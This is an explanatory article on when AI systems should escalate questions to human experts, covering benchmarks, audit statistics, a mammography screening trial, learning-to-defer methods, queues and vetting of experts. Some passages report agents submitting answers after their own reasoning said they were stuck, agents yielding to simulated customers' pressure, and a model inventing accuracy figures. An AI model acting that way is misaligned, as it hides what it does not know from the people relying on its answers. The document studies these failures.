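| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because it made the predictions more accurate but also made the model escalate less. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

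Training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeds 1. Afterwards it followed the rule almost perfectly, at ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which was not used in training. When they removed the hint, agreement with the rule fell to about 84 percent on the two sets they tried, and to between 48 and 68 percent at a ratio of 4. The model still did the sums correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent. So it had learned to use an accuracy figure it was given, and a platform that wants the same result has to produce that figure for every tenancy question. All eight models are also well behind the current leaders, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than giving advice about a lease.

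### Agents that have to notice the gap themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked each model directly whether to escalate, but a working agent gets no such reminder. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents notice, without being asked, that they need a person. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could already solve, and had annotators remove, contradict or make vague three to five necessary facts in each. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

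The agent can call a tool named ask_human, and another language model answers its questions. That model returns a missing fact if the question asks for one, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database questions in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, but only 39.3 percent when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1 to 9.4 percent, and that of GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 67.3 to 2.0 percent.

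Trinh and colleagues also scored the agents' questions. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, recall is the share of gaps it asks about, and Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 8 percent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. The best Ask-F1 on either kind of task was 57.5 percent. On the database questions, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14 percent of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59.2 percent, but only about a third of its questions addressed a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that something was missing. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, its reasoning included a statement that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway.

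Scores have risen quickly since the April results, which are now far below the state of the art. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Scale Labs' public ranking, listed Claude Opus 4.7 first in June 2026 with 27.67 percent. By October, it listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 percent, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32.

The ranking counts a task as solved if one attempt in three succeeds, but a customer normally gets one attempt. A score of 79.67 percent could mean a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 41 to 80 percent, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The score also depends on how well agents use the answers, which is a different skill from knowing when to ask. Because every task is missing information, the benchmark doesn't test whether agents avoid asking when they already have all they need. Asking is also free and instant in the benchmark,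 whereas Humwork's engineers charge for their help.

Customer-service tests come closer to the tenant's situation. In the τ-bench family, an agent follows a company's written rules while a second language model plays the customer. The banking version, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), gives the agent a tool for transferring the customer to a person, with instructions for using it. The agent should offer a transfer only when it is sure it can do nothing more, and should ask the customer before making one. If the customer wants a person for something the agent could handle, the agent should first try to help, but may transfer them after the fourth request. Special rules for particular situations can override these instructions. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agent must search about 700 documents to find the bank's rules, and software scores the 97 tasks. A task counts as solved only if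 the agent succeeds in every one of several trials, which is much stricter than Scale's requirement of one success in three.

On the older versions, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent for telephone support. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* lists GPT-5.1 first for airline service in November 2026, at 80.0 percent. OpenRouter resells access to models and runs the airline tasks mainly to compare suppliers of the same model, so its list may be missing a better model. Both scores cover whole tasks, which can fail for many reasons, so neither shows how often a model makes a wrong transfer.

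*XYEval* (2026) describes such a failure. A simulated customer demands compensation for a flight he has already taken. The agent checks the booking, correctly notes that the policy forbids a refund and is about to refuse, but transfers the customer when he asks for a supervisor. When simulated users pressed for the wrong solution, three models' scores on these service tasks fell by 25.9 to 37.2 percent. With a defence that the paper tested, they fell by 7.3 to 20.1 percent.

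Whether the transfer was a mistake depends on whose interests count. The airline saves a clerk's time if the agent refuses to transfer the customer, but a customer's request for a person was one of the triggers that should override any confidence score. These benchmarks test whether an agent follows a company's policy, and a bank that wants fewer transfers can write a policy that requires customers to ask four times.

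Some companies have run similar tests on their own systems. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and sends them to the right team in a regulated business, and reports both precision and recall above 90 percent for transfers to a person. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 customers need a person. At exactly 90 percent on both measures, the agent would transfer 1,000 customers, including 100 who didn't need a person, and fail to transfer 100 who did. To calculate these measures, someone has to know which customers needed a person.

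### Auditing the cases the AI kept

A live service can't tell from its own records whether it escalates the right cases, because experts review only the cases it escalates. Suppose a platform answers 12,000 tenancy questions in a year, and its router escalates 2,000 of them to lawyers. The lawyers find that 400 of the 2,000 drafts were wrong, so the platform knows that 1,600 escalations were unnecessary. The other 10,000 answers went straight to tenants. The platform's records would look the same whether 20 or 2,000 of those answers contained serious errors, and complaints would reveal few of them.

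The random checks that Kiyani and colleagues propose for recalibration can also test whether the right cases are escalated. A lawyer reviews a sample of the 10,000 cases that the AI kept. The sample must be random, because reviewing only the answers that customers disputed would not show how often the other answers are wrong.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the lawyer checks 300 kept cases and finds no serious error. If 1 percent of kept cases contained such an error, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The sample therefore rules out error rates above about 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but not lower ones. Among 10,000 kept cases, there could still be 100 serious errors. Since the router escalated 400 wrong drafts, the platform can claim to have caught at least 400 of 500, or 80 percent.

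In general, n clean audits give an upper bound of about 3/n on the rate of serious errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean audits, which cost $45,000 at $15 each. A single serious error among the 300 audits raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. If she catches only four in five, the bound from 300 clean audits is 1.25 percent, or 125 errors.

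Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the cost of an error. If the lawyer is always right, then under the cost rule the AI should keep a case when its error rate is below E/C, the lawyer's fee divided by the cost of an error. The platform can show this with n clean audits if 3/n is below E/C, so it needs more than 3C/E of them. For a $200 deposit and a $15 lawyer, about 40 are enough. If a wrong answer means a missed eviction deadline and a loss of $50,000, it needs about 10,000, which cost $150,000. That total is always three times the cost of one error, whatever the lawyer charges. The same $150,000 would pay for a lawyer to answer 10,000 such questions, so unless the platform expects many more than that, it should escalate them all rather than try to prove that the AI can be trusted with them.

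A platform can get more from its audits by checking some groups of cases at a higher rate than others, as long as it corrects for the difference when it estimates total errors. Say 1,000 of the 10,000 kept cases had a confidence just above the threshold, and the lawyer checks 150 of those and 150 of the remaining 9,000. She finds six errors in the first group and one in the second. The estimate is 6/150 × 1,000 = 40 errors in the first group plus 1/150 × 9,000 = 60 in the second, or 100 in all. Applying the combined rate of seven errors in 300 checks to all 10,000 cases would wrongly give 233. Skipping the second group because its confidence is high would be a mistake, since the errors that a model repeats every time it answers, which Tan and colleagues found so hard to detect, will mostly be there.

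### What a low escalation rate hides

Sellers of customer-service AI like to advertise how few questions reach a person. A platform can measure this escalation rate without auditing anything, and it can lower the rate by making the service worse. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 would cut escalations from 200 to none and raise the number of customers with wrong answers from 40 to 120. The rate also falls if the platform attracts easier questions, hides the button for reaching a person, or copies the bank's rule about asking four times. It falls when the model gets better too, so a lower rate isn't enough to show that the model has improved.

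An experiment at Alibaba shows how the cases that never reach a person can differ from the others. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 days in August 2024 on the shopping site Taobao. Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer-service workers into two groups. In one group, an AI agent handled some standard requests while the worker supervised and could take over. Workers in the other group answered every request themselves. Across the standard requests, chats in the first group were 16.8 percent shorter and customers' ratings were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale.

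The researchers then split the 11,069 chats the AI agent had handled by how they ended, and matched each chat with a similar one from the group without AI.

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI agent alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |
| A worker, after software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
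| A worker, after software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| A worker who stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

Customers in the first row were among the least satisfied, although that is the row a seller would advertise. Customers in the second row were the only group whose ratings matched those of customers served by a person throughout, but a manager whose bonus depended on a low escalation rate would want fewer customers in that row.

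Wang and colleagues think the agent's manner explains the low ratings in the first row, because its customers did not come back more often with the same problem. That is plausible, but return visits don't measure correctness either, since a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to return. Only 17 percent of chats received a rating. The matching used twelve traits of the chat, customer and worker, but none of them could identify customers in the other group who were about to get angry, so some of the damage in the third row probably comes from angrier customers and not from the AI. The system is also two years old. Still, the experiment shows that the escalation rate and customer satisfaction can move in different directions, and a buyer should ask a seller for both the escalation rate and the audited error rate among the cases the AI keeps.

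### A trial in which the missed cases came to light

Missed cases are easier to identify in breast-cancer screening than in tenancy advice, because a missed cancer usually shows up later. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan in one group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI system therefore acted as a router that determined how much expert time each woman received.

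The trial's latest publication is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the other after 19 exclusions. An earlier analysis of the same women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Radiologists' reading workload was 44.2 percent lower with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both analyses.

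Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the router sorted well, since it could have sent some dangerous scans to a single reader who missed them. So Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio is 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that the AI group's rate was at most 20 percent higher, and the interval's upper end of 1.18 is just inside that limit. The rate was lower in the AI group, but the data do not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

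Of the cancers found at screening or later, screening caught 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.031). Both groups had a specificity of 98.5 percent, so healthy women were no more likely to be called back with AI.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, because some tumours were too small to see at the screening or had not started to grow. In Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists sorted the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancer into those with nothing to see, those with minimal signs and those on which the reader had missed the cancer. Random assignment removes much of this problem, because new tumours should appear about equally often in both groups, and a difference between the groups is then due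 to the reading.

The AI score is a fallible guide to which scans need a second reader. In a Norwegian study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45.0 percent of the interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5 and 44.5 percent. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women who went on to have an interval cancer would have had their scans read by only one radiologist. The trial can't separate the effect of sorting scans this way from the effect of the AI system's other job, which was to help radiologists detect suspicious areas. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

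Much of what made MASAI work is absent when a tenant asks an AI system about her deposit. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so the AI system never answered alone, and its sorting could at worst leave a woman with one expert instead of two. The evidence supports using a score to decide which cases get a second expert opinion, but it doesn't extend to a platform that sends out 10,000 answers no human has read.

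The question was also the same for every scan, whether the breast had cancer, and the answer was yes or no. An answer to a tenancy question can be right on its main point and wrong about a deadline, and two competent lawyers may disagree about which matters more. Tenancy advice is also harder to follow up. Swedish women return for screening every 18 to 24 months, and a diagnosis in between settles whether there was a cancer. No register records what happened to tenants who followed bad advice, so a platform would have to ask them.

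Doctors' use of AI shows a similar contrast between detection and open-ended reasoning. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In it, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial gave doctors a model to consult rather than testing a router that chose which cases they should see.

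## Choosing which expert gets the case

The cost rule uses a single figure, q, for the expert's chance of being right, but an expert's accuracy varies by topic. A lawyer who gets 98 percent of deposit questions right may get only 75 percent right on rent control, while a colleague has the opposite strengths. *Learning to defer* trains a router on past cases for which the platform knows both the AI system's errors and the expert's. The router then sends each new question to whichever is more likely to be right.

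In rejection learning, a model may decline to answer and incurs a fixed penalty each time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the actual error of the person who answers next. In the paper's example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubts. The two methods are equivalent when the person is equally accurate on every case, so a single confidence threshold for all questions makes sense only if the expert is about equally good at all of them.

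### One extra output, "defer"

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method its standard form, which applies to a classifier, a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. For the tenant's deposit, the list might be "return all of it", "return part" and "return nothing". The classifier scores each answer and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag add a fourth output, "defer", with its own share. If "defer" has the largest share, the case goes to the expert.

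Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it did on each past case:

L = −ln(s_y) − [m = y] × ln(s_defer)

Here s_y is the share on the correct answer y, s_defer is the share on "defer", and m is the expert's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for putting weight on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only when the expert was right.

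Suppose the correct answer is "return all of it", and the model gives that answer a share of 0.5, the other two answers 0.2 and 0.1, and "defer" 0.2. If the lawyer was wrong on this case, the loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.69, and only a larger share on the correct answer can reduce it. If the lawyer was right, the small share on "defer" adds −ln(0.2) = 1.61, for a total loss of 2.30, so training raises that share for similar questions.

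Over many cases of the same kind, the loss is lowest when the model's best answer has a share of p/(1 + q) and "defer" has q/(1 + q), where p and q are the probabilities that the model and the lawyer are right. If the model is right 60 percent of the time and the lawyer 80 percent, the shares are 0.33 and 0.44, and the case goes to the lawyer. If the lawyer is right only 50 percent of the time, the shares are 0.40 and 0.33, and the model answers. Minimising the loss therefore gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right, without a separate estimate of either accuracy.

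This version ignores the lawyer's fee. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a fee can be added to the cost of deferring. If the lawyer charges $15 and an error costs $200, the added cost is 15/200, or 0.075. Later researchers found that adding the fee weakens the classifier, because it also spreads some of the training weight over wrong answers.

Training the model and the router together also changes what the model is good at. A small model cannot do well on every kind of case, so it does better to concentrate on those the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this in simulations with simple models and an expert who was strong on one of two groups of cases. The jointly trained system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than one that trained the model alone and then compared its confidence with the expert's. On a standard set of small photographs, where the simulated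 expert knew some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest, the advantage averaged about one point, but it was nearly eight points with only 2,000 training images. The drawback is that a model trained to leave rent control questions to lawyers will do poorly on them when no lawyer is available.

Routing can also make a system treat groups less equally than either the classifier or the expert would alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a router chose between them by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 0.449. Their own method did not do significantly better. A platform that wants to treat groups of customers equally therefore has to measure the gap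 on the answers customers finally receive.

### When the model cannot be retrained

Most platforms rent their language model and cannot retrain it. The model also writes free text instead of picking from a list, so it has no obvious place for a "defer" output. The *two-stage* method leaves the model unchanged and trains only the router. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) treats the finished model as one of the candidates the router can choose. Training the router requires only a score for each candidate's answers on past cases, which for tenancy advice means that somebody marked them right or wrong.

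With one model and one lawyer, the router gives each a score, r_M and r_L, and picks the higher. Its loss on a past case is

c_M × ln(1 + e^(r_M − r_L)) + c_L × ln(1 + e^(r_L − r_M)),

where c_M and c_L are the costs of using the model and the lawyer. Count a wrong answer as 1 and the lawyer's fee as 0.075. If the model was wrong and the lawyer right, c_M is 1 and c_L is 0.075. A router that scored the lawyer two points above the model has a loss of 0.29, and one that scored the model two points above the lawyer has a loss of 2.14. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when the candidate with the lower average cost has the higher score. That is the cost rule again, except that the router works out p and q for each kind of question.

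*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the same rule for a fixed model and a single expert, and *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) applies it to several experts with different fees. The case goes to the model or expert with the lowest expected cost, including any fee.

The theory is less reassuring when there are more than two candidates, because the guarantees that Mao and colleagues prove then assume that at most one candidate would get any given case right. On an ordinary deposit question, several lawyers and the model may all be right. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on four image datasets, the method was still 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than an earlier two-stage method, but each expert in those tests had a clear domain.

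### Why a longer list of experts can make things worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that systems trained with the usual loss perform worse when experts are added. A perfect router would not, since it could ignore the new experts. The usual loss gives every expert a "defer" output and rewards each expert who was right. The model's share for its best answer is then p divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so the share shrinks as experts are added.

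Suppose the model gives its best answer a 60 percent chance of being right and the runner-up 30 percent. With one expert who is right 80 percent of the time, the two answers' shares are 0.33 and 0.17. With 20 such experts, they are 0.035 and 0.018. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to less than 0.02, so small errors in training can reverse the answers' order.

In one test on photographs, each simulated expert knew five breeds of dog. Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7 to 48.0 percent. Liu and colleagues then changed the loss to reward only one expert per training case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. The divisor then never exceeds 2. With this change, the error rate with 20 experts was 41.3 percent.

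They also used two data sets with answers from real people. On the first, MiceBone, going from two experts to eight with the usual loss raised the error rate from 15.2 to 16.7 percent and cut the share of cases that the model kept from 61 to 44 percent, so a platform would have paid for more escalations and received worse answers. With the new loss, the error rate fell from 15.2 to 13.4 percent. On the second, Chaoyang, the error rate rose with both losses, from 1.3 to 3.4 percent with the usual loss and from 1.2 to 2.0 percent with the new one.

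All of these systems trained the model and the router together. If a platform uses the two-stage method, recruiting more lawyers can't make its language model worse, but its router still has more experts to tell apart and fewer cases for each.

### Training data when each expert has answered few cases

For each past case, the standard methods need the question, the correct answer and the answer of every expert the router might choose. Collecting 2,000 answers from each of 20 lawyers at $15 per answer would cost $600,000. A working platform usually has one lawyer's answer to each escalated question and none to the questions the AI answered itself.

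One remedy is to predict the missing expert results. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 photographs without expert answers and 5,000 with them. They trained a small model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert would be wrong, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and then trained the full system. The full system was right on 96.3 percent of new images, compared with 95.2 percent for the expert alone and 95.1 percent for a system that compared confidence scores. The expert was a simulated average of many people, and the full system consulted it on about half of the images.

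Another remedy is to have the router learn from many experts' pooled decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest this could work because people tend to make similar mistakes. For example, a platform could combine all its tenancy lawyers' records to learn which questions tenancy lawyers generally find hard. That would help the router decide when to escalate, but not which tenancy lawyer to choose.

To choose a lawyer, the platform can combine each lawyer's own record with the group's. Suppose the group is right 90 percent of the time, and the platform gives that average the weight of 40 cases. A newcomer who got 10 out of 10 right is rated at (36 + 10)/50, or 92 percent. A lawyer who got 188 out of 200 right is rated at (36 + 188)/240, or 93.3 percent, and ranks higher. This adjustment is called *shrinkage*. The weight of 40 is an assumption, and it should be smaller if the lawyers differ a lot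 from one another. The platform can rate a lawyer within one category the same way, using the lawyer's overall accuracy in place of the group's.

More elaborate methods train the router on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a few of that expert's answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites one such method, *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024).

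### When the best expert has a queue

Suppose a wrong answer costs the tenant $200 and waiting costs her $0.50 a minute. One lawyer is right 95 percent of the time but has a queue. Another is right 90 percent of the time and is available now. Both charge $15. The first lawyer lowers the expected cost of an error by 0.05 × $200 = $10, the cost of 20 minutes of waiting, so the tenant should wait for that lawyer only if the queue is shorter than 20 minutes. The table shows the tie at 20 minutes, along with a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

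| Who answers | Expected cost of error | Fee | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system, 80% | $40 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| The 95% lawyer, after 20 minutes | $10 | $15 | $10 | $35 |
| The 90% lawyer, now | $20 | $15 | $0 | $35 |

The queue also affects whether to escalate. If the better lawyer is free, the router should escalate when p is below 0.875. The threshold falls to 0.85 with a ten-minute queue and stays at 0.825 from 20 minutes on, because the second lawyer is then the better choice. The break-even wait depends heavily on the question. If the two lawyers are only one percentage point apart on it, the better one is worth a wait of at most four minutes. If an error would lead to an eviction that costs $50,000, a five-point gap is worth $2,500, which justifies waiting more than three days, as long as the deadline doesn't pass.

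So far the calculation counts only this tenant's wait. If the better lawyer needs ten minutes for the case and one other customer will be waiting behind the tenant, that customer waits ten minutes longer, which adds $5 to the cost. The break-even wait then drops from 20 minutes to 10.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this cost to later customers in the threshold. In its model, questions arrive one at a time, each with a language model's answer and one of K confidence levels. The router either sends the answer or puts the question in a single queue of limited length, served by experts who are always right. Each wrong answer, expert review and question waiting in the queue has a cost. The best policy is to escalate when the language model's accuracy at that confidence level is below 1 − M/C, where C is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the review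 fee plus the expected extra cost to everyone of a longer queue. The threshold falls as the queue grows, because M rises.

In their main test, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. A question arrives every round, and the experts have a 0.35 probability of finishing one. If experts answered immediately, the threshold would be 0.75. With these delays, it never exceeds 0.694, even when the queue is empty.

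The router doesn't know the model's accuracy at each level in advance, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if it escalates the question and an expert gets round to it. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, proceeds as follows for each new question:

1. Count how many answers at this confidence level the experts have reviewed, and how many were right.
2. Calculate a low estimate of the model's accuracy that is still compatible with those results. With no reviews yet, the estimate is zero.
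3. Work out the current threshold from the length of the queue, using the low estimates for all levels.
4. Escalate if the low estimate for this level is below the threshold.

The second step uses a pessimistic estimate because the first few reviews may be favourable by chance. If the router took them at face value, it would stop escalating that level and never get the evidence to correct its estimate. With a low estimate, it keeps escalating until it has enough reviews.

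Saketos and colleagues measure the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. In the worst case, it grows roughly as √(K × T), where T is the number of questions, so four times as many questions roughly double the total and halve the extra cost per question. If the accuracies are well away from the thresholds, the extra cost grows only with the logarithm of T. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

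Each model's confidence was the share of its 20 answers to a question that agreed. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 agreed, the larger of two small Qwen models was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. Over 100,000 questions, a router that treated this share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as a variant of KL-PBD. On mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the simple router was competitive with KL-PBD itself.

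Because the experts in this model never make mistakes and share one queue, it determines when to escalate under pressure but not whom to ask. The router also can't control the order of service, which would matter to a platform that wants to put an eviction notice ahead of a question about repainting. Saketos and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 paper by Lykouris and Weng, who train a yes-or-no classifier while deciding which cases go to human review and in what order. In both settings, the system learns only from reviewed cases, after a delay. Lykouris and Weng compare their system with a benchmark that divides reviewers' time using average arrival and service rates and reviews each admitted case immediately. Saketos and colleagues use a benchmark that is subject to the same queue as their algorithm.

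When experts have limited time, sending each question to the most accurate expert available can also reduce the total number of right answers. Suppose lawyer A is right on 95 percent of both deposit and eviction questions, while lawyer B is right on 94 percent of deposits and 80 percent of evictions. There are ten questions of each kind, and each lawyer has time for ten. A is the better choice for every question, but giving A the evictions and B the deposits produces 18.9 expected right answers, compared with 17.5 the other way round. A router that picks the best available expert as each question comes in could use up A's time on deposits.

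### Experts who get tired

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. They also found that nine people labelling simple photographs passed the attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

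The researchers built two routers that allow for changes in the expert's accuracy. One has a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, and receives the result of the last case the expert handled. They compared both with a standard router that treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. The table shows the results for the recurrent router, and the other did about as well.

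| Test | Fixed-accuracy router | Router with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, three annotators' accuracy curves | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% right | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% right |
| Chest X-rays, radiologist's working week, two groups | AUROC 0.792, 0.774 | AUROC 0.836, 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% right | 92.1% right |
| Hate speech, warm-up and then fatigue | 91.1% right | 92.5% right |
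| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% right | 93.9% right |

Most of these experts are simulated. The curves for photographs came from real annotators, but the hate-speech curves were invented, and Mou and colleagues amplified the radiologists' decline to make the routers easier to tell apart. The gains may therefore be larger than a hospital would see. In the most realistic test, they replayed 200 real answers from each of the three annotators. The router with memory gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

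Knowing the expert's recent results mattered little. Without them, the router lost at most 0.36 points on the photographs, because the position in the session already predicted most of the decline. A platform might get much of the benefit by recording how long each lawyer has been working, if the pattern repeats from day to day. When the researchers simulated a sudden drop in accuracy, the recent results became more useful. A freelance lawyer may also log in after a full day at her own firm, which the platform has no record of.

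If a router stops sending cases to a tired expert or a newcomer who had a poor first week, it gets no new evidence of whether they have improved. KL-PBD handles its version of this problem by using pessimistic estimates of the model, so uncertainty leads to a review. Pessimism about an expert would instead keep cases away from her, so the router must send her an occasional case to keep its estimate current. Mou and colleagues suggest this as future work. A platform could instead use questions with known answers, which don't put a customer at risk.

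### What commercial platforms match on

The commercial services describe much simpler matching. Pearl ranks the available experts in a question's category by score. Intuit says its AI system matches each customer with the right tax expert for their situation (Bramwell, 2025, *Intuit Unveils Consumer Platform, Incorporates Agentic AI Across Credit Karma and TurboTax*). Small businesses get a local expert who knows their industry, and customers can meet the expert by video or in person. The company counted 13,000 experts at the time.

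Subject, location and availability are sensible filters. Location can be essential, because tax and tenancy law vary by state and a lawyer needs a licence for the right one. Dozens of suitable people may remain after filtering, and the methods above would choose among them by the expected number of errors. Intuit's announcement includes no error rates for its experts and no explanation of how the matching system weighs skill against waiting time. Pearl ranks its experts, but a buyer would need to know how much of the score reflects correct answers rather than speed or customer ratings. Neither company appears to have published accuracy by expert or by type of question.

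An overall figure like Pearl's claim that more than 95 percent of first answers are right can't replace that information. If four fifths of the answers come from experts who are right 98 percent of the time and the rest from experts who are right 83 percent, the average is 95 percent. On the tenant's $200 question, the difference between the two groups is worth $30, or an hour of waiting. A platform that competes on connecting her within two minutes has little reason to tell her about that difference.

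## Checking that the experts are good enough

The routing methods require an estimate of how often each expert is right, but a newly recruited lawyer has no record to base one on. Before she starts work, the platform can check her identity and licence and give her an entry test. Afterwards, it can mix control questions into her work, ask colleagues for second reviews, audit her finished cases, collect customers' ratings, and remove her if the results are poor. The checks that come close to measuring accuracy cost far more than confirming a credential, because they require another expert's time or a question with a known answer.

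### Identity, licence and entry test

An identity check confirms that the applicant is the person named on the account. *The Expert Labor MCP*, a Terac page for people who want their AI agents to hire experts, gives an example in which the buyer is told that the expert has verified a work email address and a government ID. The check is cheap, and it helps stop a lawyer from returning under another name after the platform has removed them. It also makes it harder for one person to run several accounts.

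Duplicate or coordinated accounts are a concern in anonymous online work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people in the United States to complete surveys about drones in July and August 2025. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, 40.8 percent of those who took the standard version had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were not acting independently. On Prolific, a rival aimed at academic researchers, nobody did. An identity check at sign-up would not catch a verified lawyer who lets an assistant use her account.

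A licence check compares the applicant's name with the public register of the state that issued the licence. It takes a few minutes and catches people who never had a licence or whose licence has lapsed or is for the wrong state, such as a Nevada lawyer who might otherwise get the California tenant's question. The result goes out of date, so Google checks the licences of firms in its Local Services ads when they join and periodically afterwards. If a platform checks once a year, a lawyer who loses her licence keeps answering questions for six months on average before anyone notices.

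A licence also does not show that its holder knows the subject of a particular question. A divorce lawyer, for example, may legally answer a question about a deposit. Software engineers and appliance technicians have no comparable licence to check. American tax preparers fall between these cases. The IRS's *Understanding tax return preparer credentials and qualifications* explains that anyone with a preparer tax identification number (PTIN) may prepare federal returns, although preparers' skill and education differ. A PTIN therefore shows little more than that its holder has registered with the tax authority.

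An entry test fills part of that gap by making the divorce lawyer answer questions about deposits. Most of the cost is in writing the questions and replacing them when applicants start to share them. The test measures what someone knew on one day, and an applicant who takes it at home can get the answers from a language model. When Xu and Malkin gave the comprehension question from their survey to the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all three answered it correctly. A platform can supervise the test by video, at extra cost, or use it as a crude filter and measure accuracy on the job.

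### Control questions

A control question looks like any other case, but the platform already has the answer, perhaps because a court has decided the dispute or a panel of lawyers has agreed on the answer. In verification mode, a control question can be a draft with a known mistake. An expert's accuracy varies over the day, so the platform should spread control questions over many sessions.

Suppose a lawyer answers 50 control questions and the platform removes anyone who gets six or more wrong. If she is right 95 percent of the time, the chance of exactly k errors is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50, times 0.05^k × 0.95^(50 − k). Adding up the chances for zero to five errors gives

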